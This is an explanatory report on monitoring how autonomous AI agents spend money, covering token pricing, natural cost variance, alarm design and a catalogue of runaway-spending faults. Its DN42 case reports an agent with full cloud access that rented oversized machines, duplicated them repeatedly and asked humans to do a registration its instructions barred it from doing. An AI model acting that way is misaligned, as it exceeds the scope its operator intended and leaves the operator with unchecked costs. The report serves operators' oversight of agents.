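# Monitoring how autonomous AI agents spend: anomaly detection, layered billing alarms and the limits of reviewing results

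## How agents spend money and what it means to watch them do it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching files, running code or renting a computer, with little human input. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a person after each reply, an agent keeps working, sometimes for hours, and many of its actions cost money. Spend monitoring means tracking those costs as they arise so that the operator (the person or firm responsible for the agent) can notice a fault and stop it early. The simpler alternative is to wait until the agent has finished, then judge it by its work and its total cost.

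Coding agents are a common example. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as systems that read a code repository, reason about a problem, call tools and propose a solution with minimal supervision. In each round of work, the program sends the model a prompt, the model returns an action to take, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Bai and colleagues report that two common complaints about how providers charge for runs are that users learn the final cost only when the task is over and that they pay even if it fails.

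### Paying by the token

Most commercial models run on the provider's computers, and the provider charges by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, meters three categories: input tokens (what the program sends to the model), cached input tokens (input that the provider has recently processed and stored) and output tokens (what the model writes). The total charge is the sum of each category's token count multiplied by its rate. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and from *Pricing*, the price list of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A cache write is the one-off charge for storing new input so that later calls can reuse it.

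| Model | Input | Cache write | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

The same number of tokens costs a hundred times as much on GPT-6 Astra as on Haiku 5.5, so the choice of model alone can make a cheap run expensive. Rates can also change partway through a run. Once a prompt to Astra passes 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates and charges one and a half times the output rate for the whole request, including the tokens below the threshold.

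Some tools have their own fees. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and counts the text of the search results as input, both in that turn and in later ones. It also charges $0.08 per hour of running time for agents it hosts. The company gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The session costs $0.20 for input, $0.30 for output and $0.08 for running time, a total of $0.58 that hardly anyone would bother to monitor.

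### Why long runs cost disproportionately more

Costs do not stay at that scale, because of how agents remember. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so in the simplest design the program sends the whole history again in every round. If each round adds k tokens, the model processes k tokens in round 1, 2k in round 2 and nk in round n. The total over n rounds is

k + 2k + 3k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1) / 2.

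With k = 2,000, a run of 50 rounds processes 2.55 million input tokens and a run of 100 rounds processes 10.1 million, about four times as many. At the Opus 5.5 rate, without caching, input costs $10.20 for the shorter run and $40.40 for the longer one, although the longer run adds only 200,000 tokens of new text.

*Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the same derivation and concludes that cost grows with the square of the conversation's length. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes the same growth in a single agent that receives its full history at every turn. Both papers also describe avoiding this growth by keeping the prompt short. If the program trims or summarises the history so that no prompt exceeds a fixed size W, n rounds process at most n · W tokens. With W = 20,000, 100 rounds process at most 2 million tokens instead of 10.1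 million. The agent then has to work without the information that was removed.

Caching lowers the price of repeated text but not its volume. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that each call in a growing conversation reads the earlier text from the cache at a discount and writes only the new text, at 25 per cent over the ordinary input rate. The run of 100 rounds on Opus 5.5 writes 200,000 tokens at $5 per million and reads 9.9 million at $0.20 per million, which costs about $2.98 instead of $40.40 without caching. The run of 50 rounds costs about $0.99, so doubling the rounds triples the cost. That is a smaller increase than without caching, but still more than proportional.

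The discount is also easy to lose. By default, a cache entry expires five minutes after the start of the call that last wrote or read it. If the agent waits longer than that, for instance on a slow test, it has to pay to write the whole history to the cache again on its next call. In round 100 of the example, that raises the cost of the input from about 5 cents to $1.00, although the number of tokens is the same. A changing timestamp near the start of the prompt has much the same effect in every round. A monitor that counts only tokens would miss both problems.

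Bai and colleagues measured these effects on real software problems, using eight previous-generation models. An average coding task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn reasoning question and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about code. They attributed the gap mainly to what they call exponential growth in input, although resending a history makes total input grow quadratically. In a closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest item in every phase, both in tokens and in dollars, even though an output token on that model costs 50 times as much as a cached one on Anthropic's price list. In one run that they traced round by round, the cost of rereading the history rose slowly and steadily, while sharp peaks came from rounds in which the agent brought in something new, such as a file or a set of test results.

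A rising cost per round is therefore not in itself a sign of trouble. Without caching, round 100 costs ten times as much as round 10 even when everything works.

### Renting machines

An agent that holds the access keys to a cloud account can also rent computers, storage and network addresses. The charge then grows over time, whether or not the agent does anything further. According to *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the company bills for every second a rented machine runs, with a one-minute minimum, even if the machine stays idle and nobody connects to it. The charge for the machine ends when someone stops or terminates it.

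Other charges may continue after a machine is stopped, because it keeps its disks and AWS bills for them. Terminating a machine deletes its main disk by default but preserves any others. AWS's *Why was I charged for Amazon EC2* lists common leftovers, including disks, reserved internet addresses, stored copies of disks, and machines in a Region (one of Amazon's groups of data centres) that the customer has not checked. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* adds less obvious cases. Elastic Beanstalk, which is designed to keep applications running, automatically relaunches resources that the customer has stopped. A customer who disables a Region keeps paying for whatever is still there but can no longer access it.

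Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*, a third-party listing from April 2026, gives $55.04 an hour, or about $40,000 a month, for a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors of the kind used for AI work. One hour costs as much as 95 of Anthropic's example sessions. If an agent rents the machine at six on a Friday evening and nobody removes it until nine on Monday morning, the bill is $3,467. Token spending stops when the run ends, but charges for a rented machine continue until it is removed, so most of the bill may come after the run.

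### A twenty-dollar example

In a hypothetical case, an operator gives an agent $20 to answer customer-support tickets over eight hours. The agent starts each ticket with an empty history, so its costs do not climb as the day goes on, and similar earlier batches cost about $1.50 an hour. In hour 5, a search tool starts returning errors. The agent repeats each search several times before moving on, but it still answers the tickets.

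| Hour | Spent in the hour | Total so far | Difference from $1.50 | Multiple of budgeted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.40 | $1.40 | −$0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | $1.60 | $3.00 | +$0.10 | 0.64 |
| 3 | $1.50 | $4.50 | $0.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | $1.50 | $6.00 | $0.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | $3.00 | $9.00 | +$1.50 | 1.20 |
| 6 | $3.50 | $12.50 | +$2.00 | 1.40 |
| 7 | $3.50 | $16.00 | +$2.00 | 1.40 |
| 8 | $3.50 | $19.50 | +$2.00 | 1.40 |

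The *spending trajectory* is the record of what the agent spent, on what and when. The table shows a simple one; a fuller version would also give the model, tool and ticket behind each charge. The *burn rate* is the money spent per unit of time, which is $1.50 an hour in hour 4 and $3.00 an hour in hour 5. It can also be expressed as a multiple of the budgeted rate, the rate that would exactly use up the budget. Here the budget is $20 over eight hours, or $2.50 an hour, so the multiple is 0.6 in hour 4 and 1.2 in hour 5.

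The *baseline* is the spending the operator would expect at a given time if nothing were wrong, estimated from past data. Here it is $1.50 an hour. An *anomaly* is spending that differs from the baseline by more than a chosen amount. If the operator chooses $1.00, hour 5 is an anomaly and hour 2 is not. Choosing this amount is difficult because runs of the same task differ in cost even when nothing is wrong.

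A *threshold alarm* fires when total spending, forecast spending or the burn rate passes a set value. An alarm at 80 per cent of the budget, or $16, fires at the end of hour 7. A burn-rate alarm set at a multiple of 1.0 fires in hour 5, but one set at 2.0 never fires. An alarm on a forecast of more than $20 never fires either, because the agent has spent $9.00 by the end of hour 5, and three more hours at $3.00 each would bring the total only to $18.00.

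*Exposure* is the money spent while a fault lasts. An operator who acts on the anomaly at the end of hour 5 has an exposure of $3.00. Waiting for the 80 per cent alarm raises it to $10.00, and letting the agent run to the end raises it to $13.50. Of that $13.50, $6.00 would have gone on ordinary work anyway, so the fault wasted $7.50.

All this assumes that the operator sees each hour's spending as the hour ends. In practice, a paid action appears in the record that a monitor reads only after a *data delay*. With a three-hour delay, the operator would see hour 5's spending just as the agent finished. An alarm also only notifies the operator. A *spend cap* blocks further use when spending reaches a limit, though a cap of $20 would have made no difference here. *Reservation* is stricter. Before each call, the program sets aside the call's estimated maximum cost, and it refuses the call if the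 remaining budget cannot cover it.

### Live monitoring and later review

An operator can watch such an agent during the run, review its result or check its bill. Watching during the run means comparing the agent's spending over time with a baseline or threshold while it is still working. If machines keep running after the run ends, the operator has to keep watching them. The operator may also follow the *audit log*, the cloud provider's record of actions taken in an account, such as starting a machine, which is separate from the bill. Of the three checks, only watching during the run happens early enough to reduce exposure. However, a doubled burn rate may mean a broken tool or a difficult batch of tickets, and spending figures alone may not show which.

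Reviewing the result means looking at the work itself. The operator in the example reads the answers, finds them sound and has no reason to ask how many searches the agent needed for each one. But someone who reads only the spending record can't tell whether the answers were any good.

Reviewing the bill means examining the charges afterwards. The total is $19.50, and an operator who compares it only with the $20 limit will approve it. One who remembers that earlier batches cost about $12 would at least ask why this one cost more, but the bill may contain too little detail to explain the increase. For example, when a customer buys Claude through Anthropic's own service on AWS, Anthropic converts all token use into a single billing unit, which appears as one line on the AWS bill. The breakdown is in Anthropic's console.

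*Outcome-only review* means judging an agent afterwards by whether it did the task, by the total on the bill, or by both. The agent in the example passes both tests. An operator can learn from this kind of review whether the task was done, how much they owe and whether that fits the budget. To decide whether to stop an agent while it is running, they need live monitoring.

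## How much an agent's spending varies when nothing is wrong

To recognise abnormal spending, an operator has to know how much the cost of ordinary runs varies. Bai and colleagues measured this by having eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempt every problem in SWE-bench Verified four times. This benchmark contains 500 real software issues from the code-sharing site GitHub, each with tests that show whether a fix works. All 16,000 runs used the same agent program, OpenHands, and had no human help.

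Some of the variation came from the problems themselves. The problem that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Professional developers' estimates of difficulty predicted token use poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Of the problems that developers expected to fix in under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

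### Repeating the same problem

Cost also varied when the problem and the model stayed the same. Bai and colleagues found that, across four runs of the same model on the same problem, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. They also report that runs on the same problem can differ by up to 30 times. They do not report how often such extreme gaps occurred or which models produced them, so the average is the better guide to what to expect on an ordinary day.

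*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports similar variation across ten trials per task. The most expensive trial typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest, and the ratio exceeded 2 in roughly 72 per cent of the groups of trials.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found a typical spread that seems much lower, at 1.34 times, after running Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified problems with 15 repeats of each combination of settings. This figure is a geometric standard deviation, which measures how far runs usually lie from the middle, as a multiple. If a typical run costs $1.00 and the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs cost between $0.75 and $1.34. The ratio used by Bai and colleagues instead compares the most expensive run with the cheapest, and it grows with the number of runs because each extra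 run could be an extreme one.

The two measures can be converted. If g is the geometric standard deviation and dₙ is the average gap between the highest and lowest of n draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations, then

typical ratio of most to least expensive ≈ g^dₙ.

dₙ is 2.06 for four runs and 3.08 for ten. With g = 1.34, the formula gives ratios of about 1.8 and 2.5, close to what the other two studies measured. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the choice of statistic. Smékal's set-up also made extreme spending less likely, because the agent solved four of the five problems at least 98 per cent of the time and each run had to stop at 120 rounds or $4.

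If every problem had a spread of 1.34, a 30-fold gap would practically never occur in 16,000 runs, so some problems probably vary far more than the typical one. An operator who has seen only a few ordinary runs could badly underestimate the worst case.

Bai et al. and Smékal both found that more expensive work varied more in absolute terms. In Smékal's data, the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so the percentage variation hardly changed. This favours setting alarms at a multiple of the baseline rather than at a fixed dollar amount above it.

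### Whether higher spending brings better results

When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off, so an operator who tolerates an expensive run may not get a better result. In the more expensive runs, the agent more often viewed or edited the same files repeatedly. Bai and colleagues interpret much of this as going back and forth without progress, though they note that not every expensive run followed the pattern.

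An agent can repeat actions without being stuck. On the 230 problems that all eight models solved, about half of the file actions by Kimi-K2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder were repeats. An alarm for repeated file views would often go off while these models were working successfully.

The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved. The increase was under half a million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable problem, so they keep exploring and retrying. Nothing has malfunctioned in such a run, and while it is under way its spending can look like that of a successful run that uses many tokens.

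A more expensive agent does not reliably produce better work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) compared nine combinations of model and agent program on 65 tasks. Average token cost had no clear relation to score (correlation −0.20, indistinguishable from zero with nine data points), and the most expensive combination had the lowest score.

### Cost peaks in an ordinary run

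A live monitor tracks a run as a series of charges. Bai and colleagues traced a 31-round run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a fault in astropy, a software library for astronomers. They list six representative rounds.

| Round | What the agent did | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planned its approach | Output |
| 10 | Read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the fault | New input |
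| 17 | Wrote a test script | Output |
| 23 | Ran tests and wrote a script to check the fix | New input |
| 28 | Ran tests and cleaned up files | New input |
| 31 | Summarised the fix | Output |

Ordinary steps like these caused the sharp peaks in the run's cost, so an alarm that compared each round with the one before would go off during useful work. It could also miss a real fault, because an agent that keeps repeating a short failing command adds little new text each time, so its cost may rise more smoothly than the cost of a run that is going well.

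### Agents' estimates of their own cost

Operators can also ask the agent what a job will cost and set the alarm accordingly. Bai and colleagues tested this with the same eight models and 500 problems. The agent could explore the code and run existing tests, but it had to return an estimate of its token use instead of a fix. The instructions included a worked example.

The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the estimates account for only about 15 per cent of the variation in actual use (0.39² ≈ 0.15). Without the worked example, Sonnet 4.5's correlations were below 0.14. Every model also systematically underestimated use, especially of input tokens, where the estimates stayed low even when actual use ran into millions.

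An alarm set at the agent's own estimate would therefore fire in most runs. Multiplying every estimate by a constant could correct the average shortfall, but the correlation would stay just as weak, so the alarm would still be too tight for some jobs and too loose for others. The alarm would also depend on the agent it monitors, so an agent that mistakes a small job for a huge one would raise its own threshold. Estimating also costs money. Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third as much on estimating as on doing the task, and two older Claude models spent more than twice the cost of the task. Bai and colleagues see a more modest use for the estimates in flagging jobs likely to be expensive, so that a person can approve them first.

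Later work with newer models supports this. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) collected agents' estimates as ranges that should have contained the actual cost 90 per cent of the time. Ranges given before the run started contained it 52.7 per cent of the time. The paper also compares forecasts for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, including those from its own statistical model, also called TokenCast, which was trained on records of past runs. The table gives the average error in tokens, first for forecasts of the whole task made before it starts, then for forecasts of the remaining tokens made during the run.

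| Forecast | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| Agent's own estimate | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

Before the run, the agent's estimate was 15 per cent more accurate than a simple median, but during the run it was only 3 per cent more accurate. TokenCast had a clear advantage only once it could use evidence from the run, such as the size of the last prompt and the number of calls without progress.

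For recurring work, a trial run predicts cost better than an estimate based on other problems. When Smékal predicted the cost of each problem from the other four, the median error was 161 per cent. One trial run, costing 11 cents, cut the error to 36 per cent, and ten cut it to 25 per cent. After one trial run, an operator would still have to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the actual cost in 90 per cent of settings.

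### What changes the baseline

Smékal's main experiment tested how much the wording of a task affects its cost. Each problem had a full specification with requirements, test scenarios and success criteria. Cutting this to a heading and a short description in plain prose raised spending by 29.7 per cent on average, with no measurable effect on the success rate or on the spread between identical reruns. The average is uncertain (90 per cent interval 5.1 to 58.7 per cent), and the increase ranged from 13 to 115 per cent across problems. In a single run, a 30 per cent increase is hard to distinguish from chance. Over hundreds of runs, though, a team that starts writing shorter instructions could see its spending rise by nearly a third even though nothing is wrong.

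Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts, had a larger effect. The table shows costs and success rates for Smékal's five problems, pooled over three effort levels and eleven versions of the instructions.

| Problem | Median cost | Runs solved | Cost at maximum effort, as a multiple of low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn-14053 | $0.11 | 99.8% | 3.6 |
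| astropy-14365 | $0.18 | 98.0% | 6.5 |
| xarray-7393 | $0.46 | 99.2% | 6.0 |
| astropy-13579 | $0.72 | 99.6% | 4.4 |
| django-15503 | $1.16 | 86.3% | 4.2 |

Token use also depends on the agent program that runs the model. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, a DeepSeek model used the equivalent of 0.35 million tokens per task in OpenCode and 1.69 million in Claude Code. The type of task can matter even more. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 50,600 tokens on a set of knowledge questions and 771,200 on questions about long documents.

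Either input or output can be the larger part of an agent's bill. Bai and colleagues found that input accounted for most of the tokens and most of the cost, but in Smékal's runs output made up 2.7 per cent of the tokens and 51.1 per cent of the cost. The cost split depends on the provider's prices and on how much of the input comes from the cache, so a monitor should convert tokens to dollars before comparing models.

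A baseline is therefore usable for only one combination of model, effort setting, agent program and type of task, and the operator must re-estimate it when any of these changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends measuring cost variation across successful runs only. This keeps expensive failures from inflating the baseline.

### Evidence from everyday use

Coding benchmarks consist of isolated problems with a clear test of success, whereas people often give an agent a series of requests in one session. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for their daily work. At list prices, the median session cost $0.61 and the average $9.70, while the most expensive 1 per cent cost at least $178 each. Much of this gap comes from session length, since at least half the sessions contained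 a single request and the longest 1 per cent contained 137 or more each. The cost of a single request varied less, with a median of $0.33 and an average of $1.01, so it makes a steadier baseline.

Differences between users can be larger still. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. When they grouped the engineers' weeks by number of commits (saved sets of code changes), the week at the 90th percentile of spending in each group used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as the week at the 10th. These ratios mainly reflect how much each engineer chose to use agents and are little evidence of how much identical runs vary, but they are the kind of differences a company sees when it monitors spending by employee. Baselines also became outdated quickly. A model released during the study accounted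 for 45 per cent of all spending within two weeks.

There is less data on agents that do other kinds of work. Ouyang and colleagues repeated GPT-5.4 runs on web-style search questions, knowledge questions, long documents and code, and token use varied widely between runs in all four, but these were benchmark tasks. None of these studies measured charges for rented machines, so the spreads they report apply only to token spending.

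### Why a single fixed limit fails

Smékal's experiment shows that a fixed limit can stop good runs. The original limit of 60 rounds cut off 112 runs, disproportionately those with sparse instructions. When Smékal repeated those runs with a limit of 120 rounds, 108 finished successfully.

A limit in dollars has the same weakness. In the table of five problems, a limit of $1.00 would have stopped more than half the runs on django-15503, although the agent solved that problem 86 per cent of the time. The same limit would have let a faulty run on scikit-learn-14053 spend nine times the usual amount. A limit of $178 would have stopped only 1 per cent of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, but a session could have spent almost 300 times the typical amount before reaching it.

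Limits that adapt to the run can work better than fixed ones. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded runs and compared fixed token budgets with stopping rules based on TokenCast's updated forecasts. The forecast-based rules used 21.3 per cent fewer tokens on average and let just as many runs finish. The replay did not measure whether those runs had solved their problems.

Combining many runs also makes faults easier to see. Suppose each ticket handled by the support agent in the twenty-dollar example has the spread of 1.34 that Smékal measured. An alarm at twice the typical cost of a ticket would fire on about one healthy ticket in 100. If a fault then doubled the cost of every ticket, the alarm would miss about half of the affected tickets. But if the agent handles 25 similar tickets an hour and their costs vary independently, the random variation in the hourly total is about 6 per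 cent (30 per cent for a single ticket, divided by the square root of 25), so a doubling would be obvious. The drawback is that the operator has to wait an hour for the total.

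## How agent spending runs out of control

When spending leaves its normal range, how it grows depends on the fault. The table lists five common faults and the spending curves they produce.

| Fault | Spending per hour | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | Higher than usual but steady | A straight line with a steeper slope |
| Growing context | Rises with every round | A curve that keeps steepening |
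| Delegation to ever more sub-agents | Multiplies with each new layer | A curve that multiplies until something limits the number of agents |
| Oversized or duplicated cloud resources | Steps up and stays there | A steeper line that continues after the run |
| Stolen credentials | Jumps to an extreme level | A near-vertical rise until someone blocks the access |

Real faults can combine these shapes. A curve also doesn't prove its cause, because a retry loop and a newly rented machine both raise hourly spending to a new, steady level. To tell them apart, an operator has to check whether the money is going on tokens or machines.

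### A catalogue of overruns

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026), an independent researcher, searched the public pages where users report problems with agent software to find out how agents overspend in practice. The search covered 21 GitHub projects, including the agent-building toolkits LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and either offered a budget setting or had a report of overspending. Khan searched their reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. A report qualified if it gave a dollar loss or a multiplied token count, if it described a specific mechanism, or if a project maintainer acknowledged the problem.

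Of the 110 entries, 63 are confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun with reproducible symptoms. The other 47 are supporting entries: 28 in which a maintainer acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control, and 5 borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 into eight groups.

| Group | Entries | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
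| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control in the software | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the model provider silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate costs | 6 | 2 |

A second person classified the entries independently, and Khan measured how well the two raters agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

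kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The raters first labelled each case as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of 113 pairs of ratings. Given how often each label occurred, they would have agreed on about 35 per cent by chance, so kappa is (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement. Khan separately grouped the entries into 63 confirmed incidents and 47 others, so this score does not directly test the count of 63.

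The raters agreed much less on the mechanism, with a kappa of 0.44. They were reliable on only two of the eight groups, poor visibility (0.78) and images and other media (0.65). Retry loops rank first, but a different rater might move many entries into or out of that group. For this reason, Khan calls the groups exploratory.

The catalogue is good evidence that overruns recur across independently developed projects. It can't show how frequent they are, because Khan looked for projects and reports that mentioned overruns. As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without that filter, collected 3,461 reports and read 186 of them in full. Twelve of the projects had qualifying cases, and the four main mechanisms appeared again. Only one person classified these cases, many of them from just a title and a first comment. Entries in the main catalogue rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025,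 but the number of agent projects grew too, so Khan does not treat the rise as a trend.

The largest loss, about $2,150 reported by a single user, dominates the catalogue's total. Maintainers often fixed the bugs quickly, sometimes on the day of the report, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before it cost a user money. This is partly because a search for overruns would rarely find those that never happened.

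None of the eight groups covers rented machines or stolen keys, which caused the largest losses described below. Two of the groups, with 34 entries in total, concern missing information or controls. Those defects do more to explain why an overrun goes unnoticed or unchecked than why it starts.

### Retry loops

In a retry loop, an action fails, the model responds by trying it again, and nothing limits the number of attempts. The action may be impossible from the start, for instance because the model has invented the name of a file and keeps trying to open it. If each attempt costs c dollars and the agent makes r attempts an hour, the total after t hours is

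total = c · r · t.

At 4 cents an attempt and one attempt every ten seconds, the agent spends $14.40 an hour, or about $346 a day. It would take just over six days to reach the largest loss in Khan's catalogue. No single charge would look unusual, so an operator would have to check the number of attempts or the total.

When a conversation grows too long for the model, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts it by replacing the history with a summary. In two of Khan's entries, the program got stuck in a loop of compaction. One user reported losing $235 in four days, about $59 a day. Khan extends this to roughly $1,760 a month, assuming that the daily loss stays the same and nobody steps in.

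Total spending rises at a steady rate only if each attempt adds little to the history. Error messages several pages long make every later attempt more expensive, so spending starts to accelerate.

Articles about runaway agents often repeat an unverified story about a loop that cost $47,000. The story has no named source and no bill that anyone could check.

### Growing context

Context is the text that the program sends to the model with each call. Resending a growing history makes total input increase with the square of the number of rounds, even in a normal run, as described in the first section. This growth becomes a fault when the mechanism that should keep the context short fails or is missing.

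In the first section's example, trimming should hold the history to 20,000 tokens. If it fails, round 100 sends ten times as much input as it should. A monitor can't detect this fault during the first ten rounds, because the run looks the same as a healthy one. One of Khan's entries describes such a failure in the agent framework Mastra, whose token limiter did not act on each pass through the agent's loop.

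The maintainers of smolagents, a small agent library, chose not to trim the record of an agent's steps because, as one of them told users, doing so "would introduce silent errors". An agent that has lost part of its history may repeat work or contradict an earlier decision without any sign that something is missing. Keeping the complete history avoids this, but operators' costs rise faster as the agent takes more steps.

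Context can also grow sharply outside the agent's main loop. DSPy, a tool that improves prompts automatically, includes training data in the prompts it builds, which in one case led to a 70 per cent overshoot. In another case, a second model observing the agent's work received up to 2 million tokens in a single call. A monitor that tracked only the agent's own calls would have missed that charge.

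Images can cause a sudden jump in spending when a program passes them to the model as base64, a format that writes the image file as a long string of text. Khan records a 31-fold context overflow from one such image. If the string stays in the history, it adds to the cost of every later round.

### Delegation to sub-agents

Many agents can hand parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own prompt, history and tools. The extra cost is modest if one agent starts three helpers and waits for them. It multiplies if the helpers can start helpers of their own. When every agent starts b others and this continues for d layers, the number of agents is

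1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1).

With b = 3, four layers make 121 agents and five make 364. If each agent cost 33 cents, the median price of a request in the developer sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the bill would be about $40 after four layers and $120 after five. If each layer took two minutes to start the next, the fifth would start ten minutes into the run. An operator who checked the total every 15 minutes from the start of the run would first see it after the fifth layer had started.

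Forcepoint, a data security company, describes a milder version in which one apparently simple request can set off tens or hundreds of further operations, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* (2026). Forcepoint sells protection against such risks and the article gives no measurements, so the range is best read as an illustration. The company also points out that a badly configured automation can cause this without an attacker.

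Delegation can also defeat a budget check that would work for a single agent. Suppose three sub-agents share $1.00 and each is about to make a call that costs 50 cents. If all three check the balance before any records its spending, each sees enough money and makes its call, and together they spend $1.50. Programmers call this a race, and Khan associates it with all 11 entries in the delegation group. Each sub-agent's spending may look normal on its own, so the operator has to add up the spending of all the agents together.

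### Oversized and duplicated machines

An agent with access to a cloud account can rent a machine that is far too large, or rent the same set of machines several times. Either mistake raises the hourly charge immediately, and it stays high until someone removes the machines.

An agent's hourly costs keep rising if it repeatedly launches duplicate machines without removing them. Cloud customers often describe a group of machines in a template, which a service such as AWS's CloudFormation uses to create them. If an agent launches one more copy of the group every hour for 24 hours and removes none, it pays for 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 hours of running time, although a single copy would have needed only 24.

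A well-documented case from May 2026 involved both mistakes. It took place on DN42, a hobby network whose members link small servers and practise the routing methods used on the Internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives a participant's account. On 9 May a user called JertLinc3522 posted on the network's registration site, claiming to be a "friendly AI agent" whose operator wanted it to join DN42 and build an index of it. The agent asked the administrators to do the registration because its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. It said it had until the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

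The members told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission. It later submitted its own registration request. Some members suspected that an index meant a port scan, in which a program contacts every address to find out which services respond. Scans are fairly common on DN42, but according to Lan Tian's post, people who run them usually announce them, let others opt out and keep the request rate reasonable.

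InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. The agent rented five m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second, along with load balancers and other services. It aimed to scan at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity in case of failure. One machine's connection would have been fast enough for that rate, and most DN42 members run small virtual servers that have no use for so much traffic. Members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

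The agent then applied its CloudFormation template repeatedly, duplicating the set of machines each time. Lan Tian reports that the operator shut the agent down after 24 hours. The bill came to $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. If the spending fell within those 24 hours, it averaged $272 an hour. InfoQ does not break the bill down, so the size and timing of each increase in spending are unknown.

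The agent may not have caused all of the cost. Lan Tian describes how members set out to waste its network traffic and lured it towards pages of junk text designed to trap language models. The evidence also comes mainly from one participant and from chat logs that Lan Tian edited for formatting and relevance, and one member initially doubted that an agent had written the first message. Still, the basic fault was an ordinary one, in that the agent treated a small job as a large one and had permission to rent whatever it chose for the job.

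According to InfoQ, the operator noticed the spending only when AWS charged the card. InfoQ does not report whether the operator had set up a billing alert, so it is unclear whether an alert failed or there was none.

### Stolen credentials

Access keys are passwords that programs use, and anyone who copies one can spend the owner's money. This can happen even if the agent is working perfectly or there is no agent. The operator of a monitored account still has to recognise spending from a copied key, because the charges appear in the same place as the agent's own.

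InfoQ reports one such case from a LinkedIn post by Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day. The team had experimented with a chatbot on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from several companies, and reused existing access keys. Attackers extracted the keys from one of the agency's rented machines and used them to run Claude models.

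Two defaults made the theft more expensive. The keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting that required customers to enable each model before using it. The team had planned to use Haiku, the cheapest line of Claude models, and expected a bill below $100, but the stolen keys also worked for the expensive models. At the current prices in the first section, a token of ordinary input or output costs 40 times as much on Opus 5.5 as on Haiku 5.5.

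The agency usually spent at most about 50 cents a day, so the burst was at least 28,000 times the baseline. An alarm set at almost any sensible level would have fired if it had received the data in time. InfoQ says the card charge revealed this theft too, and again does not mention whether the customer had set an alert.

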